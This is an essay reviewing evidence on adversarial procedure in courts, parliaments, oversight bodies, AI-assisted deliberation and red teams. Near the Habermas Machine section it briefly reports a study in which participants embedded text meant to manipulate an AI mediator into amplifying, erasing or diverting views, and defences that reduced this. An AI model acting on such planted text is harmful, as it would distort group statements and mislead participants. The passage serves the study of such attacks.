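Diamond and Zeisel raised a more practical objection. Each student had only one case, whereas an overburdened public defender has many. A lawyer who sees early on that a case looks bad may spend the time on clients with better chances and try to get a good settlement or plea bargain for this one. The reviewers pointed out that experimenters could test this by giving each student several cases. If they are right, practicing lawyers may search less when a case looks bad early on, which is when the students searched more.

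### Who knows about the damaging fact

An opponent can also help by drawing out information that the other side is hiding. Michael Block and colleagues tested this in 2000, in an experiment that *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises. One party deserved to lose and held information that would discredit its case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the investigation and presentation, and the decision-maker stayed silent until the end. In the inquisitorial version, the decision-maker ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses with an interest in the result. The inquisitorial version therefore had the active judge that Damaska had found lacking in the earlier experiment.

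When only the party in the wrong knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the party in the right had a clue to what the fact was, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. For example, a used-car buyer who has found an old service receipt can ask the seller why the mileage was higher two years ago. A buyer who suspects nothing wouldn't know to ask this, and may do worse than an experienced inspector who questions every seller.

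This fits the economists' result that competition brings out the facts when both sides have access to them. It also suggests why rules requiring parties to exchange documents before a trial might matter more to accuracy than who asks the questions in court, since the exchange gives the clue to the party in the right.

In Shin's model, the adversarial judge has the advantage when the damaging fact stays hidden, because he can learn from silence. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, tested this prediction on part of the same data and found instead that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when nobody revealed the fact. In an earlier version of the work, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), they explained that the people deciding did not draw the inferences that Shin's judge draws, though his result may still hold for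 a judge who does.

Adversarial judges also tended to divide the money at stake equally. If one party is owed the full $100, an equal division always gives $50 to the wrong party. A judge who awards everything to the likelier party, and is right 60 per cent of the time, misallocates only $40 on average. However, that judge leaves the rightful party with nothing in four cases out of ten, which an equal division never does.

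Experiments on expert witnesses are more favourable to the adversarial system. In experiments by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins (2008), competition between two experts induced both to tell the truth, and the people acting as jurors made better decisions as a result. Critics of the adversarial system had expected competing experts to mislead. But inducing experts to tell the truth helps only if they would otherwise lie, and a partisan expert may sincerely believe their own testimony.

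### Advocates who come to believe their side

Arguing for a side quickly changes what people think of it, although researchers who model advocacy usually assume that lawyers know how strong their evidence is and choose how much of it to show. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students, in groups of three, acted out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Each student was randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the judge. Most students had no more than half an hour to read the materials and then argued for ten minutes.

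Afterwards, the students predicted how the Supreme Court would decide. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Those who had played judges fell in between. In some classes, half the students first read a reminder that their role as an advocate was over and that they should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference.

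Nobody needs to know the right prediction to see that something has gone wrong. The roles were random, so the two groups of advocates should have agreed on average, and at least one of them was biased. Lind and colleagues had noticed a hint of the same effect among their students. Partisans facing other partisans passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client, possibly because they had persuaded themselves that those facts were helpful. (Diamond and Zeisel offered a less psychological explanation: a lawyer may prefer to reveal a client's criminal record himself before the opponent does.)

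*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence, as well as their beliefs, motives and emotions. Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *The Adversarial Mindset* that competition in general, despite its benefits, leads contestants to adopt a self-serving view of the matter.

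The most worrying threat to accuracy is bias in witnesses whom the court expects to be impartial. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files with two standard instruments for measuring risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. In real cases lawyers can also choose a sympathetic expert, but this study assigned the experts to sides at random, so believing they worked for one side was enough to shift their scores.

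If two experts lean equally far in opposite directions, a judge who takes the midpoint may end up close to a neutral expert's view. This fails when only one side can afford an expert, and the judge cannot easily tell which expert leans further. Bias among lawyers also does harm outside the courtroom, because a lawyer who overrates a case gives the client bad advice about whether to settle. Spamann cites a laboratory experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1997) in which participants who wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating lost the bias, and the deadlocks it had caused also disappeared.

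### What the contest costs

Guerra and colleagues also ran their own experiment on cost, in which 234 students in Lausanne played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to take care, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 per cent. If harm occurred, the two spent money on their cases to contest damages of 100 points. The higher spender won, after an adjustment for the judge's own inquiries, which were worth 20 points to the party in the right in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version.

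Each litigant spent 53.1 points on average in the adversarial version and 40.6 in the inquisitorial one. Two adversarial litigants therefore spent about 106 points on a dispute worth 100, more than the 80 the model had predicted. In rounds where the parties could settle first, 51.0 per cent of adversarial disputes settled, compared with 43.5 per cent of inquisitorial ones. Pairs that failed to settle then spent even more, perhaps because they were irritated or because the more stubborn litigants were the ones left.

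The party in the right won more often under the inquisitorial version, but this is not evidence that inquisitorial judges are more accurate. The experimenters designed the judge to always lean towards the party in the right, whereas a real judge may lean towards the other party.

### Unequal lawyers

All these experiments gave the two sides similar abilities. In real trials, it is usually hard to separate the lawyer's effect from the client's, because defendants who can choose their lawyer bring different cases from the many who cannot. Philadelphia was a rare exception. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit public defender, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed 3,157 defendants whose cases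 began between 1994 and 2005.

Many defendants later changed lawyers. Only 59 per cent of those first assigned to the Association still had it at their formal arraignment, and nearly 16 per cent of those first assigned to a private lawyer had moved to the Association by then. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment under the rotation, and scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

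| | Defendants first assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of the public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | no reliable difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty to some charge | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

The effect on life sentences is the best supported of the important results. The effect on murder convictions depends on which other factors the researchers control for, and would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes they tested. Anderson had once worked for another unit of the Association, but the rotation was mechanical and left little room for anyone's preferences.

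The Association's lawyers were experienced and salaried, worked in pairs, and could call on investigators and hire experts without asking a judge for the money. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, and then up to $400 for each day in court. Anderson and Heaton cite a median of 436 hours of work on comparable federal murder cases in which prosecutors did not seek the death penalty. Over that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour. Five full days in court paid as much as all the preparation, so lawyers earned more by going to trial but nothing extra for spending more time preparing.

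Random assignment made the two groups of defendants about equally guilty. If one kind of lawyer leads to murder convictions for 56.5 per cent of such defendants and the other for 45.5 per cent, at least one of those figures is wrong, and the two error rates must add up to at least 11 per cent. We can't tell from this calculation which group had the errors. The weaker lawyers may have let innocent people go to prison for murder, or the stronger ones may have got murderers convicted of something less. The calculation also assumes that a verdict is a finding of fact, but a plea to a lesser charge is often a compromise that neither side regards as an exact account of what happened.

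The Philadelphia results show that the identity of the advocate matters a great deal even in the most serious cases. They undermine the models' assumption that each side searches competently, though they do not compare adversarial with inquisitorial procedure. A study of felony cases in four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, reported by National Affairs, found that a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened the evidence prosecutors shared with them through digital platforms, which recorded who had opened it. In Block's experiment, the equivalent would be a party who might be in the right not looking at the clue they had been given.

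### Guilty pleas

Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas rather than trials. According to the Pew Research Center, about nine in ten federal defendants pleaded guilty in the 2022 fiscal year, and just over 2 per cent went to trial. A guilty plea skips the witnesses, the cross-examination and the verdict, so these can affect the result only through what both sides expect would happen at a trial.

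That expectation can lead innocent people to plead guilty. Suppose an innocent defendant has a 30 per cent chance of losing at trial and would then serve 20 years. His expected sentence at trial is six years, so a plea offer of four looks better. If a better lawyer could cut the risk of conviction to 15 per cent, the expected sentence would drop to three years and trial would be the better choice. If he takes the offer, his false guilty plea is recorded as a confession that nobody has tested.

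Anderson and Heaton's results suggest that a guilty plea can be a good outcome for the defence. The better-funded lawyers persuaded many more of their clients to plead guilty, and those clients went to prison for less time. The researchers think the clients pleaded to lesser charges and so avoided murder convictions and life sentences, while clients of appointed lawyers went to trial more often and gained little by it. A lawyer who has investigated the case can better judge whether an offer is good, while one who has only argued for the client may share the optimism of Spamann's students.

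### Why nobody can score the verdicts

Almost none of these findings from real courts measures accuracy directly, because there is usually no independent way to check a verdict. Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because adversarial and inquisitorial courts differ in more than how witnesses are questioned. Damaska pointed out that they also differ in who collects the evidence, whether parties may agree to leave facts out, and which evidence the rules exclude. He considered these differences far more important than the manner of questioning. He guessed that inquisitorial courts receive somewhat more information in total, but that some of it may be less reliable.

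He proposed an experiment in which the researchers would know the facts. They would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and list every fact that a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and then testify, perhaps with a liar planted among them. In some trials a judge would question the witnesses, and in others opposing lawyers would prepare and cross-examine them. Some of the judges would first see other clips designed to give them a false idea of what usually happens. Each judge would submit a list of findings, and the researchers would check it against the film.

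Damaska foresaw a practical difficulty in that few people in English-speaking countries have been trained both to question witnesses and to decide the case, and few on the Continent know how to cross-examine. Most real courts also mix the two styles, so the results of comparing pure versions may have little relevance to them. Diamond and Zeisel thought the best arrangement might be somewhere in between.

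Thibaut and Walker eventually gave up part of their claim that adversarial procedure is best at finding the truth. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) recounts that their *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes about who should get what. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific questions and adversarial procedure for legal cases, where they thought a just division between the parties mattered most. Sevier found that members of the public did not share this view. They regarded a murder case with an unknown culprit as mainly a question of truth, and they associated inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair treatment. They were also more willing to accept a court's decision when the procedure suited the kind of dispute.

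## Does a legislative opposition catch mistakes in laws and budgets?

Like an adversarial trial, a parliament has opposing sides, but it has no neutral judge. Most of the people who vote on a bill have just argued about it, and in many countries the majority belongs to the government that wrote it. An opposition can therefore find a mistake and explain it clearly without getting it corrected. This also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because most studies of legislatures record whether critics changed a decision, and few record whether anything was wrong with it.

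### Questions, amendments and alarms

Opposition members question ministers and officials in committee. They also propose amendments, often without wanting them to become law. A "probing" amendment obliges a minister to explain what a clause is for, and the explanation may reveal that the clause will not work. Some legislatures can also compel officials to hand over documents.

People outside the chamber do much of the remaining work of finding mistakes. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of supervising government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In a "fire alarm", they rely on affected groups, such as farmers or patients, to bring them complaints to take up. A fire alarm takes legislators little effort because those groups watch the agency for them. It fails when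 the people harmed do not notice or have nobody to complain to.

Light (2013), in *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, applied these terms to his list of the 100 most significant investigations of the American executive between 1945 and 2012. He counted any inquiry that followed an urgent event as a fire alarm. Fire alarms made up 20 of the 42 inquiries before President Nixon's resignation and 35 of the 58 after it, while the number of police patrols hardly changed. Light thought that government failures might be coming faster, that legislators might have stopped routine monitoring, or both.

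### Manin's case for organised debate

These tools work only if somebody wants to use them. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, the political theorist Bernard Manin (2017) argues that Mill was wrong to assume that somebody will raise the objection wherever people may speak freely. He imagines an assembly discussing whether to give the police more powers. Its members differ in class, education and beliefs but all fear the same danger. Their differences help each member see an advantage the others had missed, but hardly anyone looks for drawbacks. A member with doubts may also keep quiet once he sees that most of the others are in favour, because people want to be liked.

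Even when somebody raises an objection, it may get little attention. Manin cites experiments in which groups mostly discussed facts that every member already knew, and were more likely to bring up information that supported the majority's preference. He concludes that permission to disagree is not enough, and that a deliberating body should actively encourage people to argue against a proposal. He gives the example of the Catholic Church, which once went as far as requiring a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint.

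The ancient Athenians learned the danger of hasty decisions. In 427 BC their assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and reversed the decision the next day after a debate that Thucydides records. Later, the Athenians let a citizen challenge a decree in court after the assembly passed it. The court had to hear both sides, even if nobody had opposed the decree in the assembly. The Athenians also elected five citizens to defend an existing law when somebody proposed replacing it.

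Manin cites a well-known experiment that complicates his own argument. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same studies, and each group became more convinced of what it already believed. He replies that organisers must make opposing arguments hard to ignore, but he doesn't show how much this helps. For-and-against debate also reduces many possible answers to two. Manin counts that as a merit, because citizens can more easily follow a choice between cutting a deficit now and cutting it later than a choice among many overlapping measures. But the best measure may be one that neither side is defending.

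### Opposing in order to win

Politicians also have a reason to object that has nothing to do with the quality of the bill. In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues quote Neil Kinnock, Britain's longest-serving opposition leader of the twentieth century, as saying that "the only test of a good opposition is to stop being in opposition". They also interviewed more than 120 people involved in British lawmaking. Opposition members freely admitted writing some amendments to advertise their own policies, to embarrass or split the government, or to use up committee time. One said that they had to propose amendments at a late stage, or the government would appear to be doing something right.

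When an opposition attacks nearly every bill, its attacks reveal little about which bills are faulty. Suppose 30 of 100 bills are faulty, and the opposition votes against 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 60 per cent of the sound ones. It opposes 27 faulty bills and 42 sound ones, so 39 per cent of the bills it opposes are faulty, compared with 30 per cent of all bills. Of the 31 bills it doesn't oppose, only three are faulty. In this example, an observer learns more about a bill when the opposition leaves it alone than when it opposes it. An observer can also learn a lot when one of the government's own supporters joins an attack, because supporters rarely do so.

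However, if an opposition member says that two clauses contradict each other, anyone can check the clauses, whatever her motive. The objection about motives is therefore strongest when nobody can check the criticism, as with a forecast of what a tax will do in ten years.

Manin would keep his debates separate from elections. Each would deal with one question, and most of the speakers would be experts and campaigners. Speakers could defend their own interests if they declared them, and politicians could take part if they set aside their careers and the rest of their party's programme. This might reduce attacks on sound proposals. But in the economists' models the prize for winning motivates the search, and a politician's prize is office. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* presents evidence that the prize matters. Before 1913, state legislatures chose American senators.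 After a constitutional amendment gave that choice to voters, the Senate became much more likely to investigate the executive when different parties controlled the two. The House of Representatives, whose members had always been elected by voters, showed little such change.

### What happened to 4,361 amendments

Russell and colleagues followed every amendment to 12 government bills in the British parliament between 2005 and 2012. Ministers proposed 886 amendments, and parliament agreed to 839 of them. Other members proposed 3,475. Parliament agreed to 125 of those but later overturned 99, leaving 26, or about 0.7 per cent.

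These figures do not show a common routine in which a member proposes a change, the minister promises to think about it, and the member withdraws the amendment. The minister may then return with his own version at a later stage. The researchers therefore grouped amendments with a similar effect into 2,050 "strands" and recorded who began each one. Of these, 476 contributed to a change in policy, and people other than ministers began 294 of those.

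| Who began the strand | Contributed to a change, 2005–10 | Contributed to a change, 2010–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | 101 of 102 | 81 of 84 |
| Opposition front benches | 79 of 820 | 68 of 368 |
| Government backbenchers | 10 of 80 | 35 of 106 |

Most ministerial amendments had little effect on policy, but 60 per cent of those that did affect it followed pressure from other parliamentarians. According to PSA Parliaments' *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), which introduces a book from the same project, John Griffith noticed decades earlier that many government amendments responded to other members' proposals. Shephard and Cairney, in *The Impact of the Scottish Parliament in Amending Executive Legislation*, found something similar in Scotland between 1999 and 2003. Ministers appeared to dominate until the researchers considered who had first proposed each change and whether it was substantive.

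Being right was probably not enough to win a concession. Single opposition parties began 139 of the strands that changed policy. The House of Commons, where the government normally has a majority, settled only 20 of these without help from government backbenchers. Another 105 involved the House of Lords, where no party has a majority. Strands were also more successful when more than one party supported them. In 2005–10, 20 per cent of these contributed to a change, compared with 7 per cent of those with support from only one party. In 2010–12, the figures were 33 and 20 per cent. Better objections may attract support from more parties, but that support also brings more votes.

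Some of the changes look like corrections of mistakes. One Conservative proposal made it an explicit offence to manufacture false identity cards. Another removed an exemption in a corporate manslaughter bill for public authorities with a duty of care towards children. Other changes, such as removing compulsion from the identity card scheme, settled a disagreement about what the state should do. Russell and colleagues measured influence by recording whether policy changed, and did not record whether the law improved.

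It also leaves out most of the mistakes ministers corrected before publishing a bill. Since the late 1990s, British departments have had to write a "handling strategy" before introducing a bill, listing the points parliament is likely to attack and how the department will respond. If the strategy works, the attack may never happen and so won't be counted.

### Investigating presidents

In the United States, one party often holds the presidency while another controls Congress, so researchers can compare oversight under divided and unified government. Doug Kriner and Eric Schickler, writing for Good Authority, counted nearly 12,000 days of congressional hearings that investigated the executive between 1898 and 2014. They found that when the parties are far apart, majorities in Congress investigate only presidents of the other party. Between the late 1930s and the 1970s, when the parties were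 less polarised, Congress also regularly investigated presidents from its majority party.

According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), David Parker and Matthew Dull found more and longer investigations under divided government between 1947 and 2004, but only in the House. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that unified government can also lead to a burst of oversight. When one party takes over both branches after a period of divided control, committees review decisions made by the previous administration's officials, so they are still looking for the other side's mistakes.

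All these researchers counted activity. A hundred days of hearings may expose a serious error or none, so Light tried to judge quality. He scored each of his 100 investigations on eleven attributes, such as thoroughness and freedom to investigate, and looked for evidence that the investigation had changed anything. About 32 per cent were of high quality, whether government was divided or unified. Under divided government, 47 per cent had at least a fair amount of impact, against 36 per cent under unified government, but the gap nearly disappeared after Watergate.

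Light found a bigger difference between kinds of investigator. Half of the investigations by blue-ribbon commissions, panels that Congress or the president appoints for a single inquiry, were of high quality, compared with a quarter of the rest. This is some evidence, though not strong, that more neutral investigators do better than partisan ones. The scores rest on Light's own reading of the history, and bipartisanship is one of his eleven attributes, which favors commissions. Commissions may also get the problems that both parties already want to solve. Light's list also includes only investigations that took place, so if the main effect of unified government is that nobody investigates, the list leaves out the errors that went uninvestigated.

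Partisan investigators can also cause errors. Light's example of an investigation done wrong is the House Un-American Activities Committee's 1947 inquiry into communists in Hollywood. The hearings were full of innuendo and hearsay and ended dozens of careers without reason.

### Auditing mayors

Poulsen (2021), in *Essays in Development and Labor Economics in Brazil*, came closer to measuring errors by studying Brazilian town councils with Carlos Varjão. A typical council has nine members, who review the mayor's spending and can open a commission of inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses. Federal auditors also inspect towns at random, which provides a record of wrongdoing that does not depend on what the council noticed.

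Towns that elect many opposition councillors probably differ from other towns in many ways. Poulsen and Varjão therefore compared towns where the opposition narrowly won an extra seat with towns where it narrowly missed one. An additional opposition councillor raised the chance of an inquiry by 6 percentage points, from roughly 11 to 17 per cent, and reduced the corruption that auditors found by 0.85 standard deviations. Much of this reduction in corruption was in health spending. Among mothers without education, who depend most on public clinics, infant deaths fell by 3.4 per 1,000 births.

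The effect on corruption came entirely from mayors who could stand for re-election. It also seemed to come from cases where the extra seat gave the opposition control of the council, although there were too few cases to be sure. Councillors allied with the mayor had a reason not to look for corruption. When an audit exposed a corrupt mayor and a local radio station could spread the news, the mayor's allies on the council were 10 percentage points less likely to succeed at the next election, while opposition councillors were unaffected.

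*Corruption and Legislature Size* found that larger Brazilian councils had more corruption, since each new councillor is another person who might want a share of the money. The increase was smaller where the extra seats strengthened an under-represented opposition.

The effect also depended on the kind of wrongdoing. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Can Political Opposition Decrease Corruption?* (2019), embezzlement fell, but there was no clear fall in rigged contracts or inflated invoices, perhaps because a council can spot a missing receipt far more easily than a corrupt tender. The study is good evidence that opponents deter theft that is easy to prove. But theft is deliberate, and a council that can stop a mayor from stealing may still overlook an honest mistake in a budget forecast.

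### Delay and obstruction

Opposition members can also use the same tools to waste time, and they told Russell and colleagues that they had tricks to string out committee sessions. Governments respond with timetables, which can cut out serious criticism along with the padding. Hansard (2000), the official record of the British parliament, lists 23 amendments from opposition spokesmen that had been selected for debate at three sittings in the spring of 1999 but were never reached. The bills concerned local government and the new Greater London Authority. The list is evidence of lost scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether any of the amendments would have fixed a fault.

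A government that needs votes may also give up a sound provision to get the rest of its bill through. Russell and colleagues thought that ministers usually weaken a proposal when they anticipate objections from their own backbenchers. If the original proposal was right, weakening it is a false rejection, in the terms of the hundred claims. Their data cannot separate such losses from improvements, because both appear as a change in policy.

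Delay also harms people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and advocates argued over the rules for allocating kidneys for transplant. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. Several projects now use AI to try to get the benefits of discussion in much less time.

### Drafting laws with AI in the United Arab Emirates

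In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would run the system, which would track how laws affect society and suggest changes. The government expected the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*.

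The plan has since become more cautious. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* summarises a government white paper of January 2026 that ranks coherent and clear legislation above "faster law" and has people review what the AI drafts. The system was still under development in November 2026. In Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, says the government hopes to offer it to public bodies, legislators and lawyers in 2027, still with the target of 70 per cent. In December 2026, The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reported a decree-law that requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and bars AI systems from taking over the powers of government authorities.

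The UAE has no political parties, so the system does not replace an opposition there. It is closer to a continuous police patrol. Software that compares every law with every court ruling should be good at finding gaps and contradictions, including some that no complainant would have noticed. It is less obvious how the software would find a consistent law that rests on a false belief. The white paper proposes monitoring each new law against defined measures of success, which would miss any harm that nobody chose to measure. The system is also meant to take in public opinion, which could serve as a fire alarm if officials act on it. But government specialists review its drafts, and nothing in the published plan rewards anyone for proving a draft wrong.

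### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a different approach in an experiment published in 2024. They built an AI mediator, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups of people find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built it, describe how it works:

- Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
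- A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
- A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
- The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. The group sees the winning statement or the top few, and votes on them if there are several.
- Members write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

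*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI took seconds to produce its statements, compared with minutes for the human mediators. The statements revised after a round of criticism won more approval than the first ones and gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

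These are measures of agreement, and a group can agree on something false. If all the members of Manin's frightened assembly want more police powers, the statement that wins the simulated election will probably recommend them, and the system has no step in which anyone must argue the other side. A member who knows of a serious drawback can write it in her criticism, and the revised statement may mention it. But the others will then read it as part of a compromise and won't have to answer it, and she cannot question them about their reasons.

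*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews critics who object to aiming for consensus. One of them, Volpe, argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards it, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. Reluctance to take part is another obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they already distrusted the technology.

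Later projects replace more of the human effort. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and come back, so it lets AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves participants time, but a person who never hears the opposing arguments cannot learn from them, which was the benefit Mill cared about most.

Partisans can also try to cheat an AI mediator. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested what happens when participants' contributions include text designed to manipulate the model. Such text can amplify one viewpoint, erase another or divert the mediator's statement to an irrelevant topic. Detection software, a structured format for opinions and additional training together greatly reduced the failures, although better detectors may encourage more sophisticated attacks. In a parliament, an opponent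 would have a reason to point out the manipulation, but here the other participants see only a statement that looks like a fair summary of what everyone wrote.

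## Do appointed critics and red teams find what insiders miss?

When everyone in a meeting agrees, the person in charge can still appoint someone to argue the other side. A board may ask one director to argue against a merger, and an army may have a group of officers play the enemy. Unlike a parliamentary opposition, these critics have no election to win. But they may not believe what they are saying, and whoever appointed them can usually ignore them.

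Psychologists have tested how much it matters whether critics believe their own objections, and the history of real red teams shows what tends to happen when nobody has to respond to them. Neither kind of evidence reveals much about the mistakes that everybody missed. Since 2025, AI researchers have run exercises in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it, so the organisers can count how often the second team misses it.

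### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Suppose a company plans to build a factory because it expects demand to grow. In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the plan regardless of what they believe, perhaps by listing reasons demand might stall, and proposes no alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone draws up a complete rival plan based on the opposite assumption, such as closing a factory because demand will fall, and the group debates the two plans. In authentic dissent, someone such as the sales manager objects because they believe the factory is a mistake.

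In most of the early experiments, an appointed critic was better than none. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk combined this research in 1990 and found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both improved group performance compared with expert advice that nobody contested. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish than the groups that used dialectical inquiry.

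The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether the same objections work better when they come from someone who means them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on this question. Each participant thought she was discussing a compensation claim with three other people, but the experimenters had written all the others' arguments in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two of them agreed with her that the award should be low. Depending on the version of the experiment, the third also agreed, argued for a high award because he believed in it, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments. Afterwards, the participant listed her thoughts about the case.

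*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of solutions participants proposed. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate held the view he was defending, some knew that he held the opposite view, and some knew nothing about his opinion. A sincere dissenter stimulated better results than the devil's advocate did in any of these conditions.

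Surprisingly, the devil's advocate did worse even when people knew he believed what he was saying. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. That doesn't fully account for a critic who is known to believe his own argument. Perhaps listeners can attribute his objections to his assigned role, so they feel less need to find out whether he has a point. More ideas also don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, which are hard to measure here because a compensation claim has no provably correct answer.

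*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real dissent with a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, who worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had chosen the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. People who agree with each other tend to look mainly for information that supports their choice, and a member who really disagreed prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence appeared to be an important part of the explanation, since people who feel sure of a decision have less reason to read the case against it.

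Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups put more money into a failing project. Escalation fell in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. Perhaps having a devil's advocate made the group discuss the objections instead of outvoting them, and the real disagreement meant that somebody took them seriously.

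These results conflict less than they seem to, because Schwenk's studies compared a devil's advocate with having no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate can therefore be better than no critic but worse than a sincere dissenter.

One advantage of sincere critics over devil's advocates is that their objecting at all is evidence of a problem, as when one of a government's own supporters attacks its bill. A devil's advocate objects to every plan he is given, so only his arguments can show that something is wrong.

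An assigned critic should therefore do best when he can bring out facts the group has not considered. Nemeth's experiments deliberately removed this advantage by giving both critics the same arguments. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different favourites succeeded more often, even when all those favourites were wrong, largely because they discussed the information more intensively.

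De Dreu and Weingart point out that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. When they combined studies of working teams, they found that teams with more conflict over their tasks tended to perform worse. Some of those teams may have been arguing because the work was already going badly.

### Why people are stricter with other people's arguments

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a broader explanation of why people need critics. They argued that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their attempts to persuade. Their theory predicts that people will be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, since they can wait for objections, but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's argument, since a bad one could mislead them.

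In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested whether people are more critical of reasons they believe are someone else's. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then judged reasons presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of the participants who did not notice this rejected their own reason. They did so more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply rejecting whatever they thought came from someone else.

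The clearest evidence from groups comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which ones to turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students working alone chose correctly, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

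If those groups had succeeded only when at least one student in them could have solved the puzzle alone, at most about 40 per cent would have succeeded. More did, so some groups must have worked out an answer that no member would have reached alone.

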